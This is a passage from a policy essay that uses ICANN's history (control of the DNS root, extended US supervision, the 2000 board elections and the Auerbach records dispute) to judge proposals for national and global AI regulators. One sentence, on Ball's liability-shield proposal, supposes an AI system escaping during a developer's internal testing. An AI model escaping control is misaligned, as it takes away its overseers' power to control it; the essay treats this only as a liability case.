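AI also lacks the incentive that keeps networks on the official root. Mueller describes a Nash equilibrium on a single name space, in which nobody can gain by changing course alone. A network that leaves the official root while every other network uses it mainly hurts itself. But a country that ignores a global AI rule keeps its AI, and may even gain on the countries that comply. Mueller adds that the interests involved, especially those of states concerned with national security, differ too much for agreement on a common institution.

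Mueller's remaining point is that creating ICANN set off years of power struggles even though domain names were a new resource over which almost no government had authority. A global AI body would have to take authority from powerful institutions that already have it or want it. This is a good reason to doubt a global body, but it doesn't count against a national one, because the most powerful of those institutions are national governments.

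### What could replace the root

A national body doesn't need a natural bottleneck if a government can create one. The table compares five candidates from the American debate.

| Point of leverage | Who controls it | Who can escape it | Does it work without a new statute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to deploy in the US market | Congress and the agency it chooses | People who run open-weight models privately or reach foreign services | Only partly, through export controls |
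| Chips and cloud computing | A few suppliers and the governments that regulate them | Buyers of smuggled or home-grown chips; anyone running a model on a personal computer | Yes for chip exports; no for a general duty on cloud hosts |
| Government purchasing | The executive branch | Developers that can do without government contracts | Yes |
| Protection from lawsuits | Legislatures | Developers beyond the reach of US courts | No |
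| Insurance | Insurers, and customers or lenders who insist on cover | Developers that can bear their own losses | Yes if customers insist; no if cover is to be compulsory |

Permission to deploy is the closest equivalent to an entry in the root, because a developer without it would lose access to American businesses. Officials have already imposed something similar through export controls, but only case by case. The main gap is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Thomas proposes that the supervising agency test these models at public expense and keep a registry of those that pass. Companies could deploy only registered models and would have to declare, under penalty, that they had not weakened the safeguards. The duty would fall on American businesses, which have a reason to comply, rather than on foreign developers, which don't. The proposal would do much less about criminals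 who run models in private.

Chips are scarce, physical and very hard to make, so a government can track them more easily than software. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, accepts this advantage but doubts it will last. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Smuggling followed, and within about two years the government had moved from a narrow list of products to rules on chips and large data centres around the world. Ball expects the controls to stop working once they have pushed China into building its own chip industry.

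The government does not want to deny chips to domestic developers. It could require chips that monitor what runs on them, but Ball objects that this would create a security hole at best and a means of surveillance at worst. The government could probably strike a more modest bargain, offering faster permits for large data centres in return for strict cybersecurity.

Chips also differ from the root in what happens after a cut-off. A domain stops working soon after ICANN removes it, but a finished model no longer needs the chips that trained it. Access to cloud computing is a closer match to the root, because a developer needs computing power every day to serve a popular model.

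Government purchasing is the quickest of the five to use, because the executive branch could write safety conditions into its contracts now. But a developer can easily refuse those conditions, since it would lose one large customer and could still sell to everyone else.

Ball's own proposal rewards developers for getting certified by a licensed private body. A developer that meets the body's standards and accepts a yearly audit gains protection from tort claims (civil suits for injury or loss) over harm that users cause by misusing its models. The protection doesn't apply if the developer has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the harm comes from its own use of a model, for example when a system escapes during internal testing.

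Whether developers would join depends on how much they fear being sued. If $p$ is the yearly chance of losing a misuse case, $L$ the average loss and $c$ the yearly cost of certification, the threat of lawsuits alone justifies joining only if $pL > c$. The value of $p$ depends on courts and legislatures. If they treated AI developers like telephone companies, which victims of telephone fraud cannot sue, $p$ would be close to zero and the incentive would disappear. Ball thinks the law should treat such a basic technology roughly this way, so his plan relies on a threat of lawsuits that he considers a mistake.

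The threat of lawsuits is also greater for some developers than for others. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built with models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Someone harmed by Manus would find Anthropic the easiest company to sue, however little it was to blame. Legal protection is therefore worth most to rich American developers and least to foreign ones. Open-weight developers would need it badly, because users can remove their models' safeguards and courts might hold the developers liable however careful they had been. Removable safeguards would also make certification hard to get, although Ball suggests that open-weight developers could have their own standards.

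Insurance depends on the same fear of lawsuits. An insurer can charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it. Ball recounts that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability made insurance hard to afford, or even to find, for makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment. This shows that insurers can restrain an industry, but they were reacting to a risk they could not price, and that does little to separate careful firms from careless ones. AI catastrophes would probably be at least as hard to price. Insurance also fits badly with Ball's plan, because a developer legally protected from misuse claims has less reason to insure against them.

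### National bodies and global ones

National bodies could still work despite Mueller's argument, because a country with a large market can require permission to deploy AI and enforce that rule on the businesses and cloud providers within its borders. Some users would get around the rule, but ICANN's control also has gaps and still changes how the main companies behave.

A national AI body could not copy ICANN's independence. ICANN could leave US supervision in 2016 because networks kept using the root without any government telling them to. An AI body that got its leverage from a statute would lose it if the government repealed the statute, so the body would probably depend on that government for as long as it exists. This prediction is fairly firm because it follows from the source of the leverage, not from ICANN's history alone. It would be wrong if developers kept obeying such a body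 against their own interests after it lost its legal backing.

The argument is much stronger against global bodies. A private organisation that tried to bind developers everywhere by contract, as ICANN binds registries, would have nothing to withhold from those that refused. It might do better if the main chip suppliers joined, but a separate Chinese chip industry would remove that leverage. Ball also sees no present path to global governance, but hopes private assessors could work across borders more easily than governments do. Governments could still recognise one another's approvals, as Google has proposed. This would not need a global root, because each government would rely on its power over its own market, but it would need the agreement between rival states that Mueller thinks so unlikely.

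## How US government supervision began, was extended and ended

ICANN became independent of the US government sixteen years later than planned. The Commerce Department had promised to stop supervising it by 30 September 2000, but did not stop until 1 October 2016. Most plans for an AI regulator under a federal supervisor set no date for that supervision to end, but some would begin with a voluntary or provisional phase. The reasons ICANN's provisional phase lasted so long are relevant to those plans.

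### A role with an end date

In early 1998 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency within Commerce that ran the policy, issued a draft plan for moving the DNS from government contractors to a new private non-profit. *Improvement of Technical Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), known as the "Green Paper", promised that the government would give up policy oversight "in no event later than September 30, 2000". Officials described the date as a compromise between the risk of leaving the system to an untested organisation too early and some people's fear that the government would never leave.

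NTIA's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), the final version known as the "White Paper", came out in June after more than 650 comments. It kept the date but now called it an "outside" date "to the extent that the new corporation is established and operationally stable". It did not define "stable". The fixed deadline had become conditional, and the government would judge whether ICANN met the condition.

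The legal form also changed, from a proposed regulation in the Green Paper to a statement of policy without the force of law in the White Paper. NTIA said it had dropped the binding parts in response to public comments. Froomkin pointed out that a regulation would also have needed authority from Congress, and that opponents could have challenged it in court.

ICANN and the Commerce Department signed their first agreement on 25 November 1998 (ICANN 1998). They would jointly "design, develop, and test" ways of managing the DNS, and Commerce would hand over management to ICANN once the tests succeeded. Until then, Commerce kept general oversight. Either side could leave on 120 days' notice. Neither side paid the other. Commerce estimated its own costs for the first six months at $250,000 to $350,000, including half the time of four or five employees.

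Besides this agreement, Commerce had control through a contract with ICANN for the IANA functions and a separate agreement with Network Solutions (later Verisign), the company that edited the root zone. ICANN could request a change to the root zone, but a US official had to authorise it before the company made it. NTIA's *Amendment 1*, from November 1999, also barred ICANN from changing its .com contract without Commerce's approval.

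| Date | Document | When supervision was due to end |
|---|---|---|
| February 1998 | Green Paper | 30 September 2000 at the latest |
| June 1998 | White Paper | 30 September 2000, if ICANN was stable |
| November 1998 | First agreement | 30 September 2000 |
| September 2000 | First extension | 30 September 2001 |
| September 2001 | Second extension | 30 September 2002 |
| September 2002 | Third extension | 30 September 2003 |
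| September 2003 | Fourth extension | 30 September 2006 |
| September 2006 | Joint Project Agreement | 30 September 2009 |
| September 2009 | Affirmation of Commitments | No date; control of root zone changes continued |
| March 2014 | Announcement of the handover | 30 September 2015, when the IANA contract expired |
| September 2015 | Extension of the IANA contract | 30 September 2016 |

### Why the date kept moving

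The first extension looked routine. ICANN (2000) announced that it needed up to another year to finish the work. At the third, NTIA's *Statement Regarding Extension of Memorandum of Understanding with ICANN* (2002) credited ICANN with bringing competition to the sale of domain names, whose average price had fallen from $50 to $10 a year, but said Commerce was "frankly" disappointed with the rest of ICANN's work. ICANN had not yet set up the independent review of its decisions that its bylaws promised. It had signed agreements with only four managers of country domains and had made little progress towards agreements with the operators of the root servers.

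Many of these tasks depended on people ICANN could not command, such as the root server operators and the country managers, and their reluctance counted against ICANN. NTIA admitted that ICANN's own effort was not enough for much of the work. By this standard, ICANN might have waited until 2026 for its release from supervision, given how long the root server operators took to settle their governance.

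NTIA's other reason was that "no obvious alternative exists" for running the DNS in the long term. It therefore extended the agreement, asked for quarterly reports and threatened to look for alternatives if ICANN didn't improve. The threat wasn't very credible, because Commerce also argued that an abrupt change could endanger the internet's stability. A year later, NTIA's *Statement Regarding Extension of MOU with ICANN* gave ICANN three more years and a list of dated milestones, including a strategic plan by the end of 2003. By April 2006, ICANN had sent Commerce thirteen status reports, according to ICANN's own list.

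A supervisor in this position has little reason ever to stop. If $q$ is its estimate of the chance that the body fails after it leaves, $B$ is the blame it would then receive, and $k$ is the burden of another renewal, it will renew whenever $qB > k$. ICANN could lower $q$ by doing better, but not to zero, and $k$ was tiny because renewal took only some staff time and a signature, with no vote in Congress. The model is crude, but it suggests that ICANN was unlikely to earn its release just by improving, and that renewal had to become burdensome for the government.

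In 2005 the US government also changed its aim. NTIA's *U.S. Principles on the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing System* (2005) announced that the United States would keep its "historic role in authorizing changes" to the root zone. It gave no end date and no test that ICANN could pass to end the role. A UN working group was about to report on who should govern the internet, so the timing looks like a message to other governments. The Internet Governance Project's *The Future US Role in Internet Governance* (2005) welcomed the clarity but replied that the debate had moved on and that US policy had to follow. The delay from this point on is hard to explain by ICANN's immaturity alone. US pressure over the proposed .xxx domain, at about the same time, made other governments more suspicious.

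An AI body set up provisionally will probably stay provisional for a long time if its supervisor decides when the trial ends. This applies to Thomas's idea of a voluntary forerunner created by the president and to the voluntary phase in Hassabis's plan. ICANN's record gives this prediction moderate support. It is only one case, but the incentive for a supervisor to prolong the trial is general. A supervisor that left on schedule with some tasks unfinished would be evidence against the prediction. Congress could make extensions harder by writing an end date into law and requiring a vote to extend it, although it often renews expiring laws without much debate.

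### Reviews in place of reports

The 2006 agreement gave ICANN more freedom. *US Extends ICAAN Agreement 3 Years* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2006) quotes Michael Gallagher, a former head of NTIA, as saying that ICANN would now have "less cover provided by the Department of Commerce". When that agreement ran out in 2009, the two sides replaced it with the Affirmation of Commitments, which had no end date.

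The *Affirmation of Commitments* (2009) ended ICANN's progress reports to Commerce. Teams of volunteers from ICANN's community would review its accountability, security work, effect on competition and database of domain owners. The accountability review had to happen at least every three years, and Commerce had one place on the team for that review. ICANN also promised to keep its headquarters in the United States.

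Ermert (2009) reported in *Global Oversight For Internet; US Role In Core Infrastructure Unchanged* that ICANN's chief executive, Rod Beckstrom, had declared "We're going global". The US kept its role in the core infrastructure, because a US official still had to authorise every change to the root zone. The civil society network APC noted that American influence also continued through the contract with Verisign and through California law.

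The reviewers were weak. ICANN's board had to "take action" on their recommendations within six months, but the agreement did not oblige it to accept them. The board's chair or ICANN's chief executive also helped choose each review team, together with the chair of the governments' committee. CADNA (2009), a coalition of businesses worried about abuse of domain names, complained that the overseers could not make ICANN follow through.

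The White House accord on AI has the same weakness, since each company hires its own auditor and its own board reviews progress. Such auditors are likely to produce useful reports but struggle to get an unwilling company to act on them. The wording of the 2009 agreement is limited evidence for this, because it shows what ICANN's board was free to do but not how often the board ignored its reviewers. The prediction would look wrong if developers delayed profitable releases because their own auditors objected.

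### What made the government leave

Two events outside ICANN made it politically harder for the United States to keep supervising it. The first was a conference in Dubai in December 2012, held by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, to revise an old treaty. Eighty-nine countries signed the revised treaty, but the United States and dozens of others refused, mainly because they thought it could lead to government control of the internet. American diplomats were arguing that governments should not run the internet while their own government authorised changes to its root zone.

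In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, began to reveal how much internet traffic the agency collected. The disclosures badly damaged the United States' claim to be a neutral caretaker, even though control of the root zone had almost nothing to do with the surveillance, since it doesn't let anyone read email. That October the leaders of ICANN and the other main technical bodies met in Montevideo and called for faster globalisation of ICANN and the IANA functions, so ICANN was now publicly pressing its own supervisor. In March 2014 the Internet Commerce Association's *U.S. Plans to Relinquish IANA Contract in 2015* described ICANN's next meeting as already likely to be dominated by what had started in Montevideo.

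On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it intended to hand over its role. It asked ICANN to gather a proposal from the whole community and set four conditions. The proposal had to support the multistakeholder model, keep the DNS secure and stable, meet the needs of users of the IANA services, and keep the internet open. NTIA also ruled out any proposal to replace it with a government or an intergovernmental organisation.

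NTIA said it was ending its role because ICANN had matured and the role had always been temporary. Its announcement doesn't mention Snowden, so the case that outside pressure influenced the decision rests mainly on timing. That evidence is persuasive, because Commerce had been calling the role temporary since 1998 and then acted within a year of Snowden's disclosures. The IANA contract was also nearing its end, which gave Commerce a convenient moment to decide.

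People understood the decision differently. Best Bits, a coalition of civil society groups, noted that one government's special role had troubled others for more than a decade, even though it had not been very "hands-on". UN officials welcomed a step towards "multilateral" governance, according to Scoop's *UN Officials Applaud United States Intent to Transition Oversight* (2014), although NTIA had excluded governance by many states. In CircleID's *US Gov Announces Intent to Transition DNS Functions* (2014), Mueller warned that ICANN, like any organisation, wanted autonomy and that the community would need "countervailing forces" to keep it in check. Participants took up this point and insisted on new powers over the board before they would support the handover.

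### The attempts to stop it

Some members of Congress supported the plan from the start, in statements collected by ICANN (2014), but others saw it as a giveaway. Starting in December 2014, Congress's annual spending laws barred NTIA from using its money to give up the role. In June 2015 the House voted 378 to 25 for a bill that would have given Congress time to examine the final plan, but the bill never passed the Senate. NTIA extended the IANA contract for another year, partly because of the spending ban and partly because the community needed more time.

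Senator Ted Cruz led the last campaign against the handover in 2016. He argued that authoritarian governments would gain influence over ICANN and use it to censor speech online. Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, backed him. Supporters of the handover replied that no government would get control, and that keeping US supervision would strengthen the states that wanted the UN to take over. Cruz tried and failed to have the spending clause renewed in the stopgap budget at the end of September.

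Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas sued in federal court in Texas to stop the handover two days before the contract expired. They argued, among other things, that the root zone was government property, which only Congress can give away. The Government Accountability Office had concluded earlier in September that the root zone probably wasn't government property. On 30 September Judge George Hanks declined to block the handover, and the contract lapsed that night.

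Froomkin had raised the same puzzle sixteen years earlier. It was unclear whether Commerce could give up its interest in the DNS without an act of Congress, or what it had to give up apart from some contracts, because control of the root depends on other people choosing to copy it. When the contracts ended, the root servers kept publishing the same file. No government has taken over ICANN in the ten years since, which counts against Cruz's prediction. But ICANN had received new bylaws as part of the bargain, so its later record doesn't show that the US could have safely left without them.

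### Froomkin's dilemma and ICANN's reply

Froomkin's larger complaint in 2000 was that the whole arrangement was illegal. The argument takes the form of a dilemma:

1. ICANN makes policy, and doesn't merely set technical standards. Its compulsory arbitration of trademark disputes, for example, did not necessarily follow US trademark law.
2. Suppose that Commerce reviews ICANN's decisions and can overrule them. Then they are really the government's decisions. The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, take comments and let courts review the result, and Commerce had not done this.
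3. Suppose instead that ICANN decides for itself. Then Commerce has handed public power to a private group, which the Constitution restricts. Congress had never passed a law to privatise the DNS, so Commerce could not point to a statute for support.

Froomkin presented the two cases as alternatives because much of the relationship was secret and outsiders could not tell which was true. He thought that in practice the arrangement left ICANN answerable only to a department that wanted to declare its own policy a success.

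Joe Sims, who is listed as ICANN's counsel on the 1998 agreement, and Cynthia Bauerly replied in a 2002 article that disputed the argument's first step. They argued that ICANN coordinated people who already ran parts of the internet, and that its policies took effect because those people agreed to them by contract. They also argued that Commerce had no regulatory power to delegate, because engineers and contractors had managed names without any federal regulation. If they are right, both halves of the dilemma fail.

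The reply works well for protocol numbers and other clerical matters, but less well for .com, because Commerce had helped to negotiate the .com contracts and had to approve any change to them. People who wanted a .com name also did not meaningfully agree to arbitration, since they could not get the name without it. The facts better support Froomkin's claim that ICANN made policy. It is less certain that this made the arrangement unlawful, and the Supreme Court never took up the question.

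### Why an AI regulator would need a supervisor with real power

An AI self-regulatory organization created by Congress would have statutory authority, which would avoid one of Froomkin's objections. It would still face the private nondelegation doctrine, the principle that government may not give private parties the power to make binding rules for others. Froomkin traces the doctrine to two Supreme Court cases. In *Schechter Poultry* (1935), the Court struck down a law under which trade groups drafted codes of conduct for whole industries and the president approved them. In *Carter Coal* (1936), it struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for everyone else. Similarly, three large AI developers could write a safety rule that ruins a fourth.

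Congress then rewrote the coal law so that industry boards proposed prices and a federal commission approved or changed them. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld the new version because the boards were subordinate to the commission. This is the basic reason a supervisor has to approve an SRO's rules, since approval makes them the government's own rules.

A private regulator may be unconstitutional if the government has only a weak veto over its rules. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to regulate horse racing, and allowed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to reject its rules only if they conflicted with the statute. A federal appeals court held this unconstitutional in 2022 because the commission could not question the authority's policy choices. Congress promptly gave the commission power to change the rules, and another appeals court accepted the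 amended law. Private enforcement raises the same problem, and in 2024 the appeals court in Washington temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the expulsion.

An AI SRO should therefore expect trouble in court if its supervisor can't rewrite its rules, or if the SRO can shut a developer out of the market before the supervisor has reviewed the case. This prediction is fairly strong. It rests on court decisions about other industries, and ICANN is only an illustration. It would be wrong if courts upheld a body whose supervisor could only check that the paperwork was in order. Supervision of this kind is also slow. A supervisor that must publish each rule, take comments and give reasons will need months, and the models may be out of date by then.

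Morgan's *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a different constitutional objection, about how the people who run an SRO are appointed. Morgan wrote it for the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for free markets and limited government. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires officials with real executive power to be appointed by the president, a court or the head of a department, in some cases with the Senate's consent. FINRA examines firms, enforces securities law and writes rules, but its staff are not appointed this way. Morgan concludes that FINRA is unconstitutional and that an AI version would be too.

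Morgan's objection would remain even if the SEC reviewed and approved every line of the rules. But this is the foundation's argument in a court brief, not a court's ruling. FINRA and its predecessor have regulated brokers since 1939, and a court that accepted the argument would have to dismantle much of American securities regulation. A complete victory is therefore unlikely, though judges might accept the argument for some of FINRA's powers. A cautious Congress could let the supervising agency appoint an AI body's board, as the SEC does for the board that oversees auditors of public companies, but this would make the body less independent of the government.

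### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changes

Supervision by an agency used to be somewhat independent of the president. The 1935 case *Humphrey's Executor* allowed Congress to protect the heads of certain agencies from dismissal without good cause. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the president may remove members of the FTC at will, and it expressly overruled the older case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) concludes that the heads of most independent regulators can now be removed in the same way. The Federal Reserve is an exception for now. On the same day, the Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, stay in office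 while her case continues, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

The ruling matters most for plans that would put an AI SRO under the SEC. It changes little for a body under CAISI or a Treasury official, because the president has always controlled both. In either case, nondelegation requires the supervisor to have strong control over the private body, and *Slaughter* now gives the president strong control over the supervisor. Thomas hopes that the private body can supply the independence that agencies have lost. It can supply some through its expertise and its own staff, but someone whom the president can fire must hold the power to rewrite its rules.

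So an AI SRO should expect to have little formal independence from the White House, regardless of its charter. A supervisor who repeatedly approved rules the president opposed and kept the job would be evidence against this. The main protection left is administrative procedure. A president can dismiss the head of an agency, but the replacement still has to publish a proposal, answer comments and defend the reasons before a judge. Froomkin's complaint about missing procedure is therefore more important after *Slaughter* than it was in 2000.

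The complaint fits the voluntary arrangements of 2026 even better than it fits an SRO. When OpenAI altered a model at the government's request, no agency had published a rule that anyone could comment on or challenge. If the White House task force ends up deciding what the companies' "voluntary" standards require, it will be making policy through private parties, much as Froomkin accused Commerce of doing. Unlike in that case, AI companies can still refuse, at least in principle, although export controls make refusal riskier.

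### Protection or delay

US supervision may have protected ICANN during the eighteen years it lasted. The young organisation had powerful critics, a tiny budget and no working appeals system. Commerce's backing helped it get Network Solutions to accept its authority, and probably discouraged other governments from trying to replace it. Gallagher's word "cover" supports this reading, as does NTIA's fear in 2002 that there was no replacement for ICANN.

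On the other reading, supervision by Commerce took the place of the accountability ICANN owed to everyone else. The 1998 agreement called for outside review of ICANN's decisions and for a membership that would hold it to account. Four years later the review still did not exist, but Commerce extended the agreement. ICANN's board could put off giving power to its participants as long as Commerce was satisfied. Participants got the power to remove directors only in 2016, when Commerce was ending its supervision.

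The first reading is convincing until about 2003. The second fits better after the declaration of 2005, because the government had stopped presenting its control of the root as a stage in ICANN's development. The order of events in the final years also supports the second reading. ICANN's board wanted independence, Commerce would not grant it without broad support, and participants withheld their support until the board accepted limits on itself. Those limits came from about two years of bargaining over the end of supervision, after more than a decade of supervision had not produced them.

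ICANN's participants had asked for changes for years, and they got what they wanted when the board needed their approval to end US supervision. An AI self-regulatory organization would probably never have such a moment, since its supervisor is meant to be permanent. Outsiders who want a say over its board, or a right to appeal, should therefore expect their best chance to come when Congress writes the statute. ICANN's record is only moderate evidence for this, because a scandal could create another opening later.

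## Who sits on the board and who votes

In 1998 a few people picked ICANN's first directors in private, while hundreds of others were still debating in open meetings how the new organisation should work. The participants who bargained for power over the board in 2016 had no part in choosing those directors.

### The first board

The White Paper left it to the private sector to create the new corporation, and several groups tried. The most open attempt was the International Forum on the White Paper (IFWP), a series of public meetings in 1998 that began in Reston, Virginia, and moved on to Geneva and Singapore. Tamar Frankel, a Boston University law professor who was new to the internet, chaired the first meeting. One of the organisers later recalled on CircleID that Frankel split the room into small groups, each mixing engineers, businesses and non-commercial users. A group could report to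 the full meeting only what its members had agreed on, and every group reached agreement on something.

Meanwhile Jon Postel, who ran IANA, was writing a plan with Joe Sims, the lawyer who later answered Froomkin's constitutional argument. Tech Monitor (1998) noted that ICANN's articles of incorporation looked identical to IANA's fifth draft. Oram (1998) wrote in *Historic First Meeting of the Internet Names and Numbers Corporation* that the plan left out several points on which the IFWP meetings had reached consensus, and that it came with a ready-made list of directors. NTIA had received at least two rival plans, but the Commerce Department accepted Postel's.

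ICANN (1998) announced on 26 October that it had "elected" its initial board, though nobody outside ICANN had voted. Four of the nine directors were American, three were European and two came from Asia and the Pacific; three of the nine were women. Postel had died that month, so Sims had to explain the choices at the board's first public meeting, on 14 November in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Patience, who reported on the meeting, writes that Postel had collected suggestions, selected people and asked Sims to contact them. By the time Sims did, two senior IBM executives and officials from Europe and Australia, among others, had already contacted them.

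Some of the audience called on the whole board to resign. Others asked the directors to publish how each had voted. Esther Dyson, the chair, replied that the board had decided against it. Only one director would reveal how he had voted on that question, and he had voted for secrecy. An IBM manager who was raising money for ICANN objected that broadcasting board meetings would cost too much. Karl Auerbach, an engineer and lawyer in the audience, held up a credit card and offered to buy the equipment.

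There was a case for the shortcut, because the open meetings had produced points of agreement but no list of directors, and the government wanted a corporation it could sign a contract with. But the nine were supposed to serve only until users elected directors, and they were due to leave by September 2000. In a comment on CircleID's *ICANN's Two Decades of Evolution* (2018), a reader complains that they began making policy straight away, including the compulsory arbitration of trademark disputes, while the elected seats stayed empty. Four of them then extended their own terms to November 2002. Froomkin called these four "boardsquatters" (Olavsrud, 2000, *Four ICANN Directors Called "Boardsquatters"*).

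The interim board of an AI body, like a supervisor during a trial phase, will probably stay longer than planned, and it will make lasting rules in the meantime. ICANN's record moderately supports this prediction, since interim directors anywhere will find urgent work to do. Thomas would avoid part of the problem by having Congress either name the first independent governors in the statute or set up a selection committee with members from industry, the supervisor, civil society and politics. A voluntary forerunner launched by the president would have neither arrangement. ICANN would look like a poor guide if such a body seated its permanent board on schedule, before writing any important rules.

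### The worldwide election of 2000

ICANN's original design had nineteen directors. Its specialist groups for names, addresses and protocols chose nine, users were to choose nine by a method still to be decided, and the president held the last seat. In November 1999 the board favoured having users elect a council that would pick the directors. According to the Carter Center's *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections*, after non-profit groups objected, the board agreed in March 2000 to hold a direct vote instead, for five seats, one for each region of the world.

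Anyone with an email address and a postal address could become a member for free. Applicants registered online, received a PIN by mail, and used it to activate their membership, which let them vote in October. ICANN had planned for 5,000 to 10,000 members but received more than 158,000 applications. The demand overwhelmed its servers in July and kept an unknown number of people from registering. About 76,000 applicants activated their memberships.

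The regional results below come from ICANN (2000), and most of the winners' totals from ClickZ's *The Election Is Over*.

| Region | Members | Votes cast | Turnout | Winner | Winner's votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia, Australia and Pacific | 38,397 | 17,745 | 46% | Masanobu Katoh | 13,913 |
| Europe | 23,519 | 11,309 | 48% | Andy Müller-Maguhn | almost 6,000 |
| North America | 10,694 | 3,449 | 32% | Karl Auerbach | 1,075 first choices |
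| Latin America and Caribbean | 3,571 | 1,402 | 39% | Ivan Moura Campos | majority after transfers, if any |
| Africa | 321 | 130 | 41% | Nii Quaynor | 67 |

Voters ranked the candidates. If nobody had a majority, the last-placed candidate dropped out and that candidate's ballots moved to the voters' next choices. Auerbach won this way with only 31% of first-choice votes.

Overall turnout was 44%, which pleased the company that ran the ballot because it usually saw 13 to 18% in private elections of this kind. But the 34,035 voters were about one in 15,000 of the world's roughly 500 million internet users. They were also unevenly spread across regions that had one seat each, so a vote in Africa carried about 136 times the weight of a vote in Asia and the Pacific.

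The NGO and Academic ICANN Study's *ICANN, Legitimacy, and the Public Voice* (2001) gives the most detailed account of who voted and why. Its ten research teams interviewed participants, ran surveys and read the press in each region. On 22 May 2000 Japan had 338 registrations. Many Japanese feared losing the country's only seat on the board, and an industry forum backed by the telecommunications ministry began a campaign. Member companies emailed their staff urging them to register, and later told them whom to vote for. A banner on the front page of Yahoo! Japan linked to the forum's website. By the end of July Japan had 38,931 registrations.

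China's campaign began later and grew faster. Registrations went from 71 on 19 July to 28,732 a week later, helped by a prize draw in which registrants could win a computer. The Japanese surge also made it harder for others to get on the ballot, since a candidate needed endorsements from 2% of the region's members. A Taiwanese professor fell three endorsements short. Katoh, a Fujitsu manager backed by the Japanese government and several large companies, won with 78% of the vote.

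Germany supplied 57% of Europe's applications, partly because its newspapers covered the election heavily. Müller-Maguhn was the spokesperson of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' group. The United States supplied only 12% of applications worldwide, fewer than Japan, China or Germany. CBS News explained the regional seats as a way to limit American influence, but in practice they limited the effect of the Japanese campaign to one region. Katoh received 41% of all votes cast worldwide and would have been very hard to beat on a single global ballot.

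It is debatable whether this was capture. The Japanese organisers had checked the rules and found nothing that prohibited what they did, and their campaign won one of nineteen seats. Voters in two other regions chose outspoken critics of ICANN. The Carter Center judged the election open and competitive, but said nobody could vouch for the list of voters. Its observer acknowledges having helped design the election.

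The result is a strong warning against having the public elect the board of an AI regulator. Because registration was easy and public interest was low, a few organisations were able to multiply a country's electorate a hundredfold in two months. An AI developer could show a similar banner to every user of its chatbot. Proper identity checks would stop people registering twice, but they would not stop an employer from telling thousands of employees how to vote. The warning would be weaker if a body of this kind held several open elections in which no employer, government or developer could deliver a bloc of votes.

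### One elected director and the records

Auerbach, the man with the credit card, joined the board in November 2000 and asked to see its general ledger. California law gives every director of a non-profit corporation "the absolute right" to inspect its records, and ICANN's bylaws contained much the same promise. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Tentative Decision* (2002) sets out what happened next:

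1. In December 2000 ICANN's president replied to a written request that the organisation first needed a procedure for such inspections.
2. The procedure arrived in September 2001, about ten months after the first request. It let the chief executive attach conditions whenever records were confidential.
3. In October Stuart Lynn, the new president, required Auerbach to sign a confidentiality statement and refused to provide electronic copies.
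4. Auerbach would not sign, but offered seven days' notice before disclosing anything. Lynn refused.
5. A committee of the board found Lynn's terms reasonable, and Auerbach sued.

By then Auerbach had been a director for well over a year, and management had shown him a single page, about staff travel, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Petitioner Karl Auerbach's Reply Brief* (2002). On 29 July 2002 Judge Dzintra Janavs ruled that both the procedure and Lynn's letter broke the law, and added that the full board had apparently never adopted the procedure. Auerbach, who had only a few months left in his term, got access without a confidentiality agreement. However, the Associated Press reported that he had to give ten days' notice before releasing anything marked confidential, so that ICANN could go back to court.

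A board seat is much less useful without the right to see what management sees. Auerbach won because a state statute explicitly gave him that right, and it still took twenty months. Independent governors of an AI body should expect more resistance, since its files would include unreleased models and tests of biological and hacking risks, which are dangerous to leak. Some governors might need security clearances to read them. The executive branch grants clearances, so the government could decide which governors understood the most important cases, even if it had no say in their appointment. This prediction rests more on how classified information works than on Auerbach's case. A statute that guaranteed every governor equal access, with a court to settle disputes quickly, would remove most of this problem.

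Auerbach was also unusual in voting against resolutions. *Public Participation in ICANN*, a Harvard study of the organisation's early years, counted the board's recorded votes and found that 597 of 723 resolutions passed without dissent. Only ten of the 42 people who had been directors ever voted against anything. Unanimity can mean that directors settle their differences before the vote, so the count is weak evidence of capture. The study also found many postings on ICANN's public message boards but, on some key issues, very few substantive comments from users, so inviting public comment did not replace giving users a vote.

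### Lynn's reform

In ICANN's *President's Report* (2002), Lynn proposed ending the elections, less than five months after the letter that the court later struck down. The report called elections by a self-selected pool of unknown voters "fatally flawed". Lynn argued that the world has no electoral roll and no consistent way to check people's identities. A free membership created for one purpose invites fraud and capture, and its voters may be motivated by concerns unrelated to keeping domain names working. The argument over user seats had also taken up much of ICANN's time and money for three years without agreement.

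Lynn proposed ending the elections and creating a new board of fifteen. Governments would nominate five members, a nominating committee would propose five, and the heads of ICANN's main groups and its chief executive would fill the rest. Lynn thought that governments, for all their faults, had a better claim to represent the public than a few thousand volunteers. A board committee dropped the government seats in May, according to Mondaq's *ICANN Committee Refines Governance Reform Proposal* (2002), but the elections were not restored. The bylaws adopted that December let the nominating committee fill eight of the fifteen voting seats.

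Lynn had a good point about the voters. The law professor Jonathan Weinberg, quoted in Caslon Analytics' *ICANN and UDRP*, argued that elections, even well-run ones, could bring more communities into ICANN but could not make it reflect everyone online. A nominating committee can also look for skills the board lacks, balance the regions, and recruit capable people who would never win a popular vote.

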